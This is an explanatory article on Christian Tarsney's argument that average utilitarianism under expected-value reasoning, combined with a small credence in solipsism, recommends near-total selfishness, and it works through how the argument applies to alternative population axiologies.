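# Tarsney's argument that average utilitarianism implies solipsistic egoism

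## What is average utilitarianism, and how does it handle uncertainty?

Average utilitarianism (AU) is the view that the value of a world is the average lifetime welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. It is one answer to the question of how to compare worlds that hold different numbers of people. In *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2021) argued that someone who accepts AU and deals with uncertainty in the standard way should act almost entirely for her own benefit, because there is a tiny probability that she is the only being in existence.

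### Averages and totals

A population axiology is a theory that ranks possible worlds by how many welfare subjects they contain and how well those subjects' lives go. A welfare subject is a being whose life can go well or badly for it, which on most views includes many animals as well as humans. As Greaves explains in the survey *Population axiology*, each world includes everyone who is ever born, from the remote past to the remote future. A number represents how well each life goes as a whole, and theorists usually set zero at the point where a life becomes worth living.

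Total utilitarianism is the view that a world's value is the sum of everyone's lifetime welfare. AU takes the same sum and divides it by the number of subjects. For a world with n subjects at welfare levels w₁ to wₙ:

- total value = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ
- average value = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n

If two worlds have the same number of subjects, the two theories always agree on which is better, since dividing both sums by the same n cannot change their order. They come apart when the numbers differ. Consider a small, happy world and a larger one whose inhabitants have much less to enjoy:

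| World | Subjects | Welfare of each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 80 | 8 |
| B | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |

Total utilitarianism ranks B above A, while AU does the reverse. Henry Sidgwick distinguished the two views in *The Methods of Ethics* and favored total utilitarianism, as Gustafsson and Spears note in *Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism Can Be Worse for All Affected* (2023).

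World B also shows why many people are uneasy with totals. We could keep adding subjects beyond its 100, and for any world, however good, total utilitarianism prefers some enormous world in which nobody's life is more than barely worth living. Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. AU avoids it because a world of lives at level 1 has an average of 1, however many lives it contains. A more positive argument for averaging, from Grill's *The Sum of Averages* (2023), is that a huge total may mean that everyone is thriving or merely that there are very many people, whereas a very high average means that many people must be living great lives.

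### The view from behind the veil

The best-known argument for AU comes from the economist John Harsanyi. In it, a purely self-interested person chooses between societies from behind what John Rawls called a veil of ignorance, knowing nothing about their own position, talents or circumstances. In a passage reproduced in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism*, Harsanyi reasons that a rational chooser with an equal chance of taking anybody's place would rank societies by the arithmetic mean of their members' utilities. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, Harsanyi (1975) notes that he used the veil device in the 1950s, before Rawls did.

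A handout for a political philosophy course (Pomona College, 2022) gives a case with five positions. Under one set of principles the five people get 10, 45, 40, 70 and 50, and under the other they get 60, 25, 30, 20 and 65. A self-interested chooser with a one-in-five chance of each position multiplies every figure by 1/5 and adds up the results, which gives 43 for the first set and 40 for the second. These are also the averages, so the chooser picks the same set as an average utilitarian would.

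This works for populations of different sizes only if the chooser is sure to exist. Suppose instead that 1,000 possible people stand behind the veil, only some of them will exist, and never existing counts as zero. Each person's expected welfare is then 80/1,000 in world A and 100/1,000 in world B, so a selfish chooser would pick B, the world with the higher total. Rawls had a different objection. He saw no objective grounds for assuming that the parties have an equal chance of being anyone, and he proposed that they choose the option whose worst position is best, a rule known as maximin.

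AU has never had a large following. Tarsney counts Harsanyi, Michael Pressman, and the ecologist Garrett Hardin, who wrote "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968), among its advocates. In *A Defence of Average Utilitarianism* (2015), Pressman acknowledges a near consensus that the view is absurd but argues that we should endorse it.

### Two older objections

The consensus rests partly on what AU implies about adding people. If ten people in torment are each at −90, adding ten more at −50 raises the average to −70, so the addition counts as an improvement under AU even though every added life is miserable. In a happy world of ten people at 10, adding one person at −5 lowers the average to about 8.6, while adding ten people at 2, all with lives worth living, lowers it to 6. AU therefore ranks adding the one bad life above adding the ten good ones, which population ethicists call the Sadistic Conclusion.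 Gustafsson and Spears describe a possible reply. Because AU never requires comparing existence with nonexistence, its defenders can deny that "negative" welfare means anything. But they would then have to give up the ordinary thought that some lives are worse than no life at all.

The other objection is that, under AU, whether having a child makes the world better can depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. Suppose a couple could have a child whose lifetime welfare would be 4, and the only other people in history are ten ancient Egyptians. If the Egyptians each had welfare 6, the child lowers the average to about 5.8 and makes the world worse. If they each had welfare 2, the child raises it to about 2.2 and makes the world better. The child and its parents are the same in both cases. Grill complains that new discoveries in Egyptology could therefore reveal that a life we thought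 made things better in fact makes them worse. A defender of AU can answer that the Egyptians' welfare really is morally relevant, but few people seem to find this convincing.

AU lacks separability, the principle that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, puts it as the principle that when we compare outcomes, we may ignore anyone whose welfare and existence are unaffected. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, treat the lack of separability as the general source of objections like the Egyptian one, because in a non-separable theory, facts about the people already in a population can affect which of two additions to it is better. Total utilitarianism is separable, since a child at welfare level 4 adds 4 to the total no matter how many ancient Egyptians there were or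 how well they lived.

Both objections are about creating lives. An average utilitarian who knows how many welfare subjects there are can reasonably hope to avoid such problems by only improving lives that already exist. But if she doesn't know how many there are, the subjects she can't affect matter to her choice again, for a different reason.

### Expected value

Most real choices involve uncertainty, and an axiology that only ranks worlds does not include a rule for choosing between gambles. The standard rule is to maximise expected value. An act's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. These probabilities are credences, meaning how likely the person choosing thinks each result is.

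Harsanyi used the following case to argue against maximin. You can take a dull, badly paid job in New York or an excellent one in Chicago, but you would have to fly to Chicago, and the plane might crash. There are two possible states of the world, crash and no crash. Suppose, for illustration, that the poor job is worth 10, the excellent job 100 and death −10,000, and that the chance of a crash is one in a million.

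- New York: 10 in either state, so the expected value is 10.
- Chicago: 0.999999 × 100 + 0.000001 × (−10,000), which is about 99.99.

The Chicago job has a much higher expected value. Maximin recommends New York however safe the plane is, because death is the worst possible outcome. Harsanyi thought it extremely irrational to let conduct depend wholly on a very unlikely mishap, regardless of its probability. Expected value weights the crash by its probability, so in this example it barely affects the result. But expected value has no built-in cut-off below which a possibility stops counting, so a small probability can decide the choice if the stakes are proportionally large. If death were worth −100 million instead, the same one-in-a-million chance would subtract 100 from the expected value of the Chicago job, and New York would be the better choice.

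The most straightforward way to extend AU to gambles is to take the average welfare in each state, weight it by the probability of that state, and choose the act with the highest expected average. Gustafsson and Spears call this Ex-Post Average Utilitarianism, because the averaging takes place within each final outcome. One alternative is to calculate each possible person's expected welfare, conditional on her existing, and then average across people. Another, due to Teruji Thomas, divides expected total welfare by expected population size. The ex-post version has the advantage of fitting ordinary expected utility theory, and it is the version Tarsney assumes in his argument.

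### How population size dilutes a benefit

If a world has N welfare subjects with a total welfare of W, their average welfare is W/N. Giving one of them one more unit of welfare raises the average to (W + 1)/N, an increase of 1/N. Tarsney cites an estimate that about 10¹¹ humans have ever lived, so even if no other animal counted, a unit of welfare given to one person would raise the average by only about 10⁻¹¹. Grill finds this dependence on population size implausible for people who already exist, because if the population turned out to be twice as large as we had supposed, every improvement to someone's life would be worth half as much as we had thought.

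When N is known and the choice does not affect it, dividing by N scales every option's value by the same factor, so the ranking does not change. Uncertainty about N can change the ranking, because the same benefit raises the average by less in states with more people. Gustafsson and Spears give an example with two equally likely states and two people, Ann and Bob. Bob exists in both states, and Ann exists only in the first.

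| | Prospect A, state 1 | Prospect A, state 2 | Prospect B, state 1 | Prospect B, state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | does not exist | 1 | does not exist |
| Bob | 1 | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 7 | 5 | 1 |

Ann's situation is the same under A and B, so the choice affects only Bob. B is better for him, because it gives him an even chance of 1 or 9, while A gives him an even chance of 1 or 7. Yet AU recommends A, because the expected average is 4 under A and 3 under B. In state 1, Bob gains 8 units from B, but Ann also exists, so the average rises by only 4. In state 2, he gains 6 units from A and is the only person, so the average rises by the full 6. Total utilitarianism does not divide by the number of people, so it recommends B, which has an expected total of 5.5, compared with 4.5 for A.

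A unit of welfare that someone will receive only if the world has N subjects adds the agent's credence in that state, divided by N, to expected average welfare. Suppose an agent is 99% confident that there are 1,000 subjects and gives the remaining 1% to there being only ten. A unit delivered in the large world contributes 0.99/1,000, or 0.00099, while a unit delivered in the small world contributes 0.01/10, or 0.001. The contributions are almost equal, although she thinks the large world is 99 times as probable, because a given benefit moves the average further in a small world. This is true even if the small world is the worse of the two according to AU.

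### Solipsism and two kinds of selfishness

Solipsism is the hypothesis that only oneself exists, and that the apparent world of objects and other people is a product of one's imagination. Tarsney contrasts it with what he calls realism, the hypothesis that the external world and other minds are real. His argument requires only that people assign solipsism some small credence, not that they believe it. If solipsism is true, the population size N is 1, the smallest it can be when anyone is choosing, so a benefit to oneself raises average welfare by its full amount.

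The "egoism" in Tarsney's title refers to selfish behavior that AU could recommend under uncertainty. AU gives every welfare subject's interests the same weight in the average, including those of the person choosing. An average utilitarian could still end up acting selfishly if, given her credences, helping herself were the most promising way to raise the average. Tarsney describes this sort of egoism as "de facto, impartially motivated". It differs from ethical egoism, the theory that each person should do whatever is best for herself and that the welfare of others gives her no reason to act except where it serves her own. An average utilitarian who somehow became certain that other people were real would lose her reason for putting herself first, whereas an ethical egoist would not.

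Caspar Oesterheld pointed out this problem with AU before Tarsney did, in a short blog post from March 2017 titled "The average utilitarian's solipsism wager". Tarsney came across the post while revising his paper and credits Oesterheld with the observation. He knew of no other discussion of the problem, and no discussion at all that extended it to other population axiologies.

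## How does a tiny chance of solipsism make selfishness the better choice?

The argument in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* has four premises:

- AU is the correct way to rank worlds.
- Under uncertainty, a person should choose the act with the highest expected value.
- If realism is true, the world contains an enormous number of welfare subjects.
- A person's credence in solipsism should not be absurdly small, which Tarsney takes to mean no lower than about 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion.

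### How many welfare subjects are there?

More than 8 billion humans are alive today, alongside perhaps 10¹¹ wild mammals and at least 10¹³ fish. Average utilitarianism also counts everyone who lived in the past, so Tarsney needs a total for the whole history of animal life. He multiplies the number of animals alive at any time by the number of years and by the yearly births per living animal. Most wild animals die young, so one birth per animal per year is a low estimate.

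| Who counts | Alive at any time | Years | Births per animal per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals only | 10¹¹ | 66 million | 1 | 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| All vertebrates | 10¹³ | 500 million | 10 | 5 × 10²² |

The mammal estimate starts at the mass extinction that ended the age of dinosaurs, and the vertebrate estimate starts shortly after the Cambrian explosion, when most major animal groups appeared. Both leave out insects and other invertebrates. They also leave out everyone not yet born, because future numbers are harder to estimate and may depend on what we do. Giving one individual one more unit of welfare raises the average by at most 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the mammal estimate and 2 × 10⁻²³ on the vertebrate estimate. Using low estimates favors average utilitarianism, because the case for selfishness gets stronger as the population grows.

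### Ava's choice

Tarsney imagines an average utilitarian named Ava, who can either take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand units each to a thousand other people, a million units in all. Her credence in solipsism is 10⁻⁹. She believes that if realism is true, there are 10¹⁸ welfare subjects (the mammal estimate rounded down). The table shows how much each option raises average welfare.

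| Option | If realism is true (credence 1 − 10⁻⁹) | If solipsism is true (credence 10⁻⁹) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help others | 10⁶/10¹⁸ = 10⁻¹² | 0 | about 10⁻¹² |
| Help herself | 1/10¹⁸ = 10⁻¹⁸ | 1 | about 10⁻⁹ |

Ava is almost certain that realism is true, and if it is, helping others does a million times as much good as helping herself. But if she is alone, there is nobody else to help, and her one unit raises the average by a full unit. Even when weighted by the one-in-a-billion chance that she is alone, that gain is a thousand times the expected gain from helping others. So under AU, she should take the unit.

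The example assumes that the unit is worth the same to her whether or not other people are real. That is probably true of a good meal, but it might not be true of a lasting reputation, since under solipsism nobody else would exist to remember her.

To find the point at which the recommendation changes, let p be Ava's credence in solipsism, N the population if realism is true, and B the total welfare she could give to others instead of taking one unit. Helping herself has the higher expected value when:

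p + (1 − p)/N > (1 − p)B/N

When p is small and B is large, this is roughly p > B/N. In Ava's case B/N is 10⁶/10¹⁸, so she should be selfish at any credence above about 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion. With the vertebrate estimate, the break-even credence falls to 2 × 10⁻¹⁷.

Multiplying both sides by N/(1 − p) gives the condition in another form:

B < 1 + pN/(1 − p)

The right-hand side is how many units others would have to gain before Ava should give up one of her own. For small p it is about 1 + pN, and for Ava that is roughly 10⁻⁹ × 10¹⁸, or a billion. In other words, she should give her own interests a billion times as much weight as anyone else's. The same formula gives the approximate weight for other credences and populations:

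| Credence in solipsism | Humans only (10¹¹) | Mammals (10¹⁸) | Vertebrates (5 × 10²²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 100 | 10⁹ | 5 × 10¹³ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 10⁵ | 10¹² | 5 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10⁻² | 10⁹ | 10¹⁶ | 5 × 10²⁰ |

If only humans count and her credence in solipsism is 10⁻⁹, Ava should weigh one unit for herself as heavily as a hundred units for others. She should then choose the altruistic option after all, since it gives others a million units and the selfish option gives her only one. Even in the original example, she is not completely selfish. Giving one unit to each of the more than 8 billion people now alive would outweigh one unit for herself, but not ten.

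### The same choice under total utilitarianism

A total utilitarian with Ava's credence would help the others. The expected total gain from helping is (1 − 10⁻⁹) × 10⁶, or just under a million units, compared with one unit for the selfish option. The possibility of solipsism still slightly favors selfishness, but a unit for oneself adds one unit to the total whether the world contains one subject or 10¹⁸. A total utilitarian would need to be more than 99.9999% confident in solipsism to choose the selfish option.

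*Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney*, a forum post defending AU, makes this comparison with Tom, a total utilitarian. If his credence in solipsism is p, Tom helps others whenever the benefit to them is more than 1/(1 − p) times the benefit to himself. At a credence of one in a billion, that factor is barely more than 1. In *Weighing in solipsism*, LNE (2023) asked how an effective altruist with a 50% credence in solipsism should act. MichaelStJules suggested in a reply that helping 40 others could be better than helping oneself even at 95%. This holds for a total utilitarian, because a 5% chance of giving the same benefit to each of 40 people is worth twice as much as a certain benefit to oneself.

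Doubt about other minds leads to extreme selfishness in Ava's case because AU divides by the number of subjects, and solipsism changes that number by a factor of 10¹⁸. Such doubt need not have this effect in general.

### How likely is solipsism?

Readers are most likely to question the credence premise. Tarsney sees several attractions in solipsism. It is simple, posits very little, and fits well with old arguments for doubting the external world that philosophers may never have satisfactorily refuted. It also answers the question "Why am I me?", because there is nobody else I could have been. He admits that outright endorsements are hard to find, but adds that a solipsist would have little reason to publish one.

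Tarsney estimates a reasonable credence in solipsism in stages. Because experts agree so little about basic metaphysics, he thinks nobody should be more than 90% confident that common sense has the fundamental nature of the world roughly right. That leaves at least 10% for the possibility that common sense is badly wrong. He thinks much of this, but no more than nine-tenths, should go to possibilities that nobody has thought of, which leaves at least 1% for the known alternatives to common sense. He doesn't think any of these is many orders of magnitude more probable than solipsism, or that thousands or millions of them are about as plausible. He concludes that his credence in solipsism should be at most a few orders of magnitude below 1%, and gives 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻² as the range of reasonable credences.

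The lower end of that range leaves plenty of room for error. If a million alternatives shared the 1% equally, solipsism would still get 10⁻⁸, ten times Ava's credence. The assumption that no known alternative is vastly more probable than solipsism is weaker. If a few alternatives should get nearly all of the 1%, dividing by the number of alternatives gives no useful lower bound.

Tarsney also asked people on social media for their credences in solipsism. Of the 32 who responded, those who gave a single number gave answers from 0 to 0.5, with a median of 10⁻² and a mean of about 0.105. When he added a few people who had given ranges, counting each at the bottom of the range, the median dropped to 10⁻⁶. He calls the survey extremely unscientific, and respondents had nothing to lose by answering carelessly. A median that changes by a factor of 10,000 when a few people are added is a weak guide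 to what anyone should believe, although both medians are well above 10⁻⁹.

In *1% Skepticism*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2015) recommends a credence of around 0.1% to 1%, give or take an order of magnitude, in all radically skeptical scenarios combined, meaning scenarios in which a large share of our ordinary beliefs is false. He gives roughly 0.1% each to three possibilities: that he is dreaming, that he is in a small or unstable computer simulation, and that he is badly wrong about his place in the cosmos. He thinks there are positive grounds for each doubt. For example, people dream every night, and some researchers think that dreams can feel just like waking life.

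Without such grounds, Schwitzgebel's credence is much lower. He sees no good reason to give even 10⁻⁶ to the idea that aliens put his brain in a vat last night. He lists solipsism among his skeptical scenarios but does not give it a figure. In a 2022 draft of his book *The Weirdness of the World* (2024), he considers whether anything exists beyond his own experience and finds "no good grounds for doubt" that something does. This suggests that his credence in solipsism, like his credence in the alien scenario, is below 10⁻⁶, and that Tarsney may be wrong to think no known alternative is far more probable than solipsism. However, a credence below 10⁻⁶ can still be well above 10⁻¹².

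Part of the book's case comes from Schwitzgebel and Moore's experiments in *Experimental Evidence for the Existence of an External World*. They argue against radical solipsism, the view that one's own conscious mind is the only thing in the universe. In one experiment, Schwitzgebel guessed which of 20 four-digit numbers were prime, while what seemed to be an Excel spreadsheet gave its own answers. When he checked by hand, he found that he had been right about 11 and the spreadsheet about 19. In another, his seeming collaborator Alan Moore beat him in 17 of 20 games of speed chess. If nothing existed beyond his conscious mind, it would be odd for anything to keep outperforming it.

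These results are some evidence against radical solipsism, but they do not show that anyone else has welfare. A spreadsheet can find primes without having welfare, and Schwitzgebel acknowledges that a chess machine could have beaten him as easily as Moore did. He also leaves open the possibility that the external world is an unconscious part of himself. AU's implications here depend on whether there is a second welfare subject. *Epistemological Solipsism as a Route to External World Skepticism* discusses the possibility that other people appear to be sentient but have no mental life. If that were true of every other creature, N would be 1 even if planets and bodies were real. Ava's credence in solipsism should therefore include such worlds.

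A stronger case for a very low credence in solipsism adapts the philosopher Michael Huemer's argument, in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories* (2016), that you are probably not a brain in a vat. In a discussion of *Knowledge, Reality, and Value*, Huemer explains that the brain-in-a-vat theory doesn't predict our actual experiences very well, because it is about equally compatible with so many others. We could add assumptions until the theory predicts exactly what we see, but each addition makes it less probable to begin with. Something similar seems true of solipsism, since a lone mind could have experienced almost anything, not just an orderly world full of apparent people. If solipsism starts with a probability of 1% and makes our experiences 10¹⁵ times less likely than realism does, its probability falls to about 10⁻¹⁷, far below Ava's break-even point.

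But Ava would also have to be extraordinarily confident in this reasoning. If she gives it a one-in-a-million chance of being mistaken, and would have a 1% credence in solipsism if it were, that possibility alone adds 10⁻⁸ to her credence in solipsism. Schwitzgebel similarly argues that philosophical proofs that he is awake can't make him certain of it, because he isn't sure enough of the theories behind them. It is hard to see how anyone could justify a credence below one in a trillion on a question like this, unless some principle, such as treating one's own existence as evidence against solipsism, lowers it as the population grows. The right credence in I-am-alone hypotheses may well be lower than Tarsney's 10⁻⁹, but selfishness would still be the better choice for Ava at credences down to a thousandth of that, and at far lower ones on the vertebrate estimate.

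### Being deceived without being alone

Most of Schwitzgebel's scenarios contain other welfare subjects, so his whole 1% should not go into Ava's calculation. If you are dreaming, you are presumably asleep in a world with other people. If you are in a simulation, somebody probably built it, and there may be many other simulated people. Boltzmann brains, brains that form by chance out of disorganized matter, are a worry mainly in universes so vast or long-lasting that huge numbers of them would form.

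In these scenarios N remains large, so a benefit to yourself still barely changes the average. Suppose Ava has a 0.1% credence that she is dreaming in a world of 10¹⁸ subjects. In that case, one unit of welfare for herself adds 10⁻³ × 10⁻¹⁸, or 10⁻²¹, to expected average welfare. Her credence in solipsism is a million times smaller, but the same unit in the solipsistic case adds 10⁻⁹, a trillion times as much.

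Schwitzgebel estimates that, if some skeptical scenario is true, there is a 10% to 50% chance that his family, readers and audiences do not exist. Other people could still exist in their place, such as whoever is running the simulation. To account for doubt about whether another person is real, he multiplies the value of that person's pleasure by 0.998, and he finds even that slight tilt toward selfishness unwelcome. This discount reflects only the chance that the particular person does not exist. Under AU, the chance that nobody else exists has a much larger effect.

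### In what sense is this egoism?

Tarsney's published abstract (2021) lists "an unexpected argument for ethical egoism" as one way to read the result. But Ava's motive for acting selfishly is still impartial, so the argument gives no reason to be selfish to someone who rejects average utilitarianism.

The recommendation also differs from person to person. Ava thinks she might be the only person who exists, and another average utilitarian, Ben, thinks the same about himself. They agree about which worlds are better, yet AU recommends that each favor their own interests. Ava has no reason to hope that Ben follows this advice, because Ben can act only if he exists, and if he does, Ava is not alone and he could do much more good by helping others.

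If everyone follows the advice, the results can be terrible by AU's own standard. Suppose 1,001 average utilitarians each face Ava's choice, and each could give every other person a thousand units. If they all did so, each would receive a million units. Instead, each takes one unit for herself and gets nothing more. None has miscalculated, since each is allowing for the possibility that the other thousand do not exist.

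An average utilitarian who acted on this reasoning might still do a fair amount of good. The pleasure she takes in helping people counts as her own welfare, and she would have it even if solipsism were true. Schwitzgebel notes that kindness is often more pleasant in the short term than selfish pursuits such as money and career. But she would rarely have reason to make a real sacrifice for others, such as donating a kidney to a stranger.

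## Which other theories of population value does the argument catch?

AU makes Ava selfish because it divides a benefit to anyone by the number of subjects who ever live. That number is about 10¹⁸ if realism is true and 1 if she is alone. A theory that divides by a smaller number should make her less selfish, and a theory that doesn't divide at all should leave her altruistic.

### Hurka's versions of averagism

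In *Average Utilitarianisms*, Thomas Hurka (1982) pointed out that "average utilitarianism" names a family of theories. Happiness is spread over people and times, and a theory can add or average across each. When it averages, the order of the two steps usually matters too. Hurka described six versions in that paper and five more in a sequel, numbered A1 to A11. Tarsney's AU is A1, which adds up the happiness within each life and then averages across lives.

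The table shows roughly how much weight Ava should give her own interests, compared with anyone else's, under five of these theories. Her credence in solipsism is still 10⁻⁹. The calculations assume that 10¹¹ mammals have been alive at any given time for 66 million years, and that Ava and the people she could help each live for 80 years.

| Version | Value of a history | Weight on her own interests |
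|---|---|---|
| A1 (AU) | Total happiness in each life, averaged across lives | a billion |
| A2 | Average happiness at each moment, added up across moments | 100 |
| A4 | Average happiness at each moment, averaged across moments | tens of millions |
| A5 | Average happiness in each life, added up across lives | 1 |
| A6 | Total happiness at each moment, averaged across moments | 1 |

Under A2, a benefit today affects only today's average, so the dead don't count. Ava would then give the million units to others. But if her credence in solipsism rises to 1%, her weight on herself is a billion again and the problem returns. A2 also has a notorious flaw. If almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year and one person enjoys only 900, that person lowers the average at every moment, and Hurka concludes that A2 requires us to kill him.

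*Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* notes that averaging across times makes the result for six of the versions (A3, A4, A6, A8, A9 and A11) depend partly on how long the agent would exist if solipsism were true, compared with how long the universe contains welfare subjects if it is false. Sixty-six million years is about 800,000 times as long as an 80-year life, but that factor makes little difference at a one-in-a-billion credence in solipsism, which is why A6 is nearly harmless. A4 also divides by the number of subjects alive at each moment, and the two factors together are enormous.

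Only A5 and A10 avoid the argument entirely. Under A5, a benefit to one person counts the same however many other people there are. But Hurka thinks A5 and A6 are probably the least attractive of his first six theories. A5 leads to the Repugnant Conclusion because it adds across people. It also averages within each life, so it implies that someone who has enjoyed 1,000 units a year should die rather than live on at 900.

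A7 averages the lifetime welfare of present and future people and ignores the past. Tarsney says this somewhat reduces the problem, though how much depends on the future. Tarsney and Thomas (2024) calculate in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that there would be about 10¹⁷ future humans if the population stayed near its present size for the next billion years. Ava's weight on herself would then be about a hundred million even if no other animals counted.

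Ignoring the past can also set people with the same values against each other. Tarsney and Thomas give an example in which two agents each maximise average welfare in their own future. The first agent creates one person, who will either have welfare 0 and die before the second agent chooses, or have welfare −1 and live after that choice. The second agent then creates either three people with welfare 5 or one person with welfare 6. If the first agent creates the person at 0, the second will create the one person at 6, and the average in the first agent's future will be 3. If the first creates the person at −1, the second will create the three people at 5, and that average will be 3.5. So the first agent creates the person at −1, although both agents would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

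### Averaging within generations

Grill proposes a different way to keep ancient Egypt out of the calculation. His "sum of averages" view takes the average lifetime welfare of everyone born in each period, such as a year, and adds up these averages. It therefore divides a benefit to Ava or one of her contemporaries by the size of a single birth cohort. With one birth a year per living mammal, a one-year cohort has 10¹¹ members, and Ava's weight on herself is about 100. If we count all vertebrates, with ten births a year for each of 10¹³ animals, her weight on herself is about 100,000. In both cases she should give away the million units. But Grill recommends the view only for possible future lives with positive welfare, so he may want a different theory for choices like Ava's, which concern people who already exist.

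In *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, Tarsney, Geruso and Spears reply that birth cohorts aren't morally relevant. If they were, the number and welfare of ancient Egyptians would still matter to an ancient Mesoamerican deciding whether to have a child, although neither people could have known about the other. Couples might also have reason to avoid conceiving in a year when periodical cicadas hatch, because the insects would enlarge the cohort and a happy child would raise its average by less.

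The most damaging example has the same three people in both outcomes. In outcome B, one of them is born later than in outcome A, and all three are one unit worse off.

| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare of those born in period 1 | 21 and 31 (average 26) | 30 (average 30) |
| Welfare of those born in period 2 | 11 (average 11) | 10 and 20 (average 15) |
| Sum of averages | 37 | 45 |

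The person who moves was below the first period's average and is above the second's, so moving them raises both averages. The sum of averages ranks B higher, although B is worse for everyone. Average and total utilitarianism both rank A higher.

### Variable value views

Many people think that an extra happy person matters more when there are few people than when there are very many. *Value and population size* (Hurka 1983) sets out principles that capture this thought. In the simplest version, the value of a world is its average welfare multiplied by a function of its population size, f(N), which rises with N but levels off. The theory approximates total utilitarianism for small populations and AU for large ones.

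Tarsney tests this with the function

f(N) = 1 − 1/(1 + 10⁻⁹N)

which is the same as N/(N + 10⁹). Multiplying by the average, W/N, gives a simple formula for the value of a world with total welfare W:

V = W/(N + 10⁹)

This is the average we would get by adding a billion imaginary subjects with zero welfare to every world. They make almost no difference to a world of 10¹⁸ subjects, but if Ava is alone, her one unit is divided by about a billion instead of by 1.

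With Ava's numbers, the altruistic option now has an expected value of 10⁶/10¹⁸, or 10⁻¹². The selfish option has an expected value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, with 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹⁸ coming from the possibility of solipsism and another 10⁻¹⁸ from realism. The altruistic option's expected value is about 500,000 times as large.

Tarsney then introduces Valerie, who accepts this variable value view and has the same credence in solipsism as Ava. She thinks there are 10²² subjects if realism is true, which is the vertebrate estimate rounded down. She can take one unit for herself or give one unit each to a thousand others.

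| Option | If realism is true | If solipsism is true | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help others | 10³/10²² = 10⁻¹⁹ | 0 | about 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Help herself | 1/10²² = 10⁻²² | about 10⁻⁹ | about 10⁻¹⁸ |

The selfish option is better by a factor of ten, and Valerie should give her own interests about 10,000 times as much weight as anyone else's. But her altruistic option is much smaller than Ava's. If she could give away a million units, as Ava could, she should do it, even with 10²² subjects.

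We could protect the theory further by making f level off at a larger population. If we replace the billion in the formula with a larger number K, Valerie's weight on herself is roughly 1 + pN/K, where p is her credence in solipsism. With K at 10¹³, it falls to about 2. But the theory would then behave like total utilitarianism for any population much smaller than 10¹³. Ten billion people at welfare 100 would have a value of about 0.1, so they would rank below an enormous population at welfare 1, which would have a value close to 1. People who adopt a variable value view to avoid such rankings would lose much of what they wanted from it.

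### Rank-discounted utilitarianism

The economists Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber defended a theory in 2014 that gives priority to the worst off. It lines up all N subjects from worst off to best off and gives each one less weight than the one before:

V = βw₁ + β²w₂ + … + βᴺwₙ

Here w₁ is the welfare of the worst-off subject, wₙ is the welfare of the best-off one, and β is a constant between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, the weights are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on. The worst-off subject has the same weight however large the population is, so a larger population does not dilute everyone's interests, as it does under AU. But a subject has almost no weight if a great many others are worse off.

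Tarsney illustrates the problem with Ragnar, who accepts the theory with β = 0.99999. Ragnar has a credence of 10⁻⁹ in solipsism and believes that there are at least 10¹⁸ subjects if realism is true. He can take one unit for himself or give one unit each to a million others, none of whom is among the billion worst off. With so many subjects, he would be very unlikely to be able to help any of that billion. But if solipsism is true, he is the worst-off subject and can easily help himself.

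A subject at rank one billion has a weight of 0.99999 raised to the power of a billion, or about 10⁻⁴³⁴³. If all million beneficiaries had this weight, helping them would add 10⁶ × 10⁻⁴³⁴³ = 10⁻⁴³³⁷. If Ragnar is alone, his own unit adds 0.99999, which is about 10⁴³³⁷ times as much. The preprint of Tarsney's paper gives this ratio as 10⁴³⁴³ in the text, but the figures in its table imply 10⁴³³⁷. The larger number is the ratio for helping one person instead of a million. Even after adjusting for Ragnar's tiny credence in solipsism, the selfish option is more than 10⁴³²⁸ times better in expectation.

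With these numbers, Ragnar should still give up his unit to provide one unit to any of the roughly two million worst-off subjects. But the weights shrink so quickly that adding more beneficiaries far above rank two million hardly helps. Giving one unit to every subject above rank one billion would add only about 10⁻⁴³³⁸ in total.

A defender could choose a β much closer to 1. Tarsney thinks this would be ad hoc and would probably make the theory almost indistinguishable from total utilitarianism in practice. The choice of β would also depend on how many subjects we think there are. Suppose β is 1 − 10⁻¹⁸. In a population of 10¹⁸, the best-off subject then has about 37% as much weight as the worst-off one, so there is no swamping. Among the 10¹¹ humans who have ever lived, the weights differ by no more than one part in ten million, so the theory is practically the same as total utilitarianism.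 But if we came to believe that there were 5 × 10²² subjects, the best-off one would have a weight of about 10⁻²¹⁷¹⁵, and the swamping would return.

A better repair is to stop the weights from falling to zero. Tarsney and Thomas discuss a version of rank discounting in which the weights level off at a positive number. If that number were 0.01, Ragnar's million units for others would be worth at least 10,000, and his own unit would be worth at most about 0.01 under realism plus a billionth from solipsism, so he should help the others. The drawback is that this version also behaves like total utilitarianism when the population unaffected by his choice is large enough, at least for people who are no worse off than the worst-off members of that population.

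### Theories with a maximum value

Total utilitarianism escapes Ava's problem, but it has the opposite difficulty that a tiny chance of creating an astronomical number of happy people can outweigh almost anything. One remedy is to put upper and lower limits on how good or bad a world can be. For instance, if T is total welfare and K is a positive constant, we could use

V = T/(K + |T|)

which always lies between −1 and 1. An extra unit of welfare has the most effect when the total is near zero and less and less as the total moves away from it in either direction.

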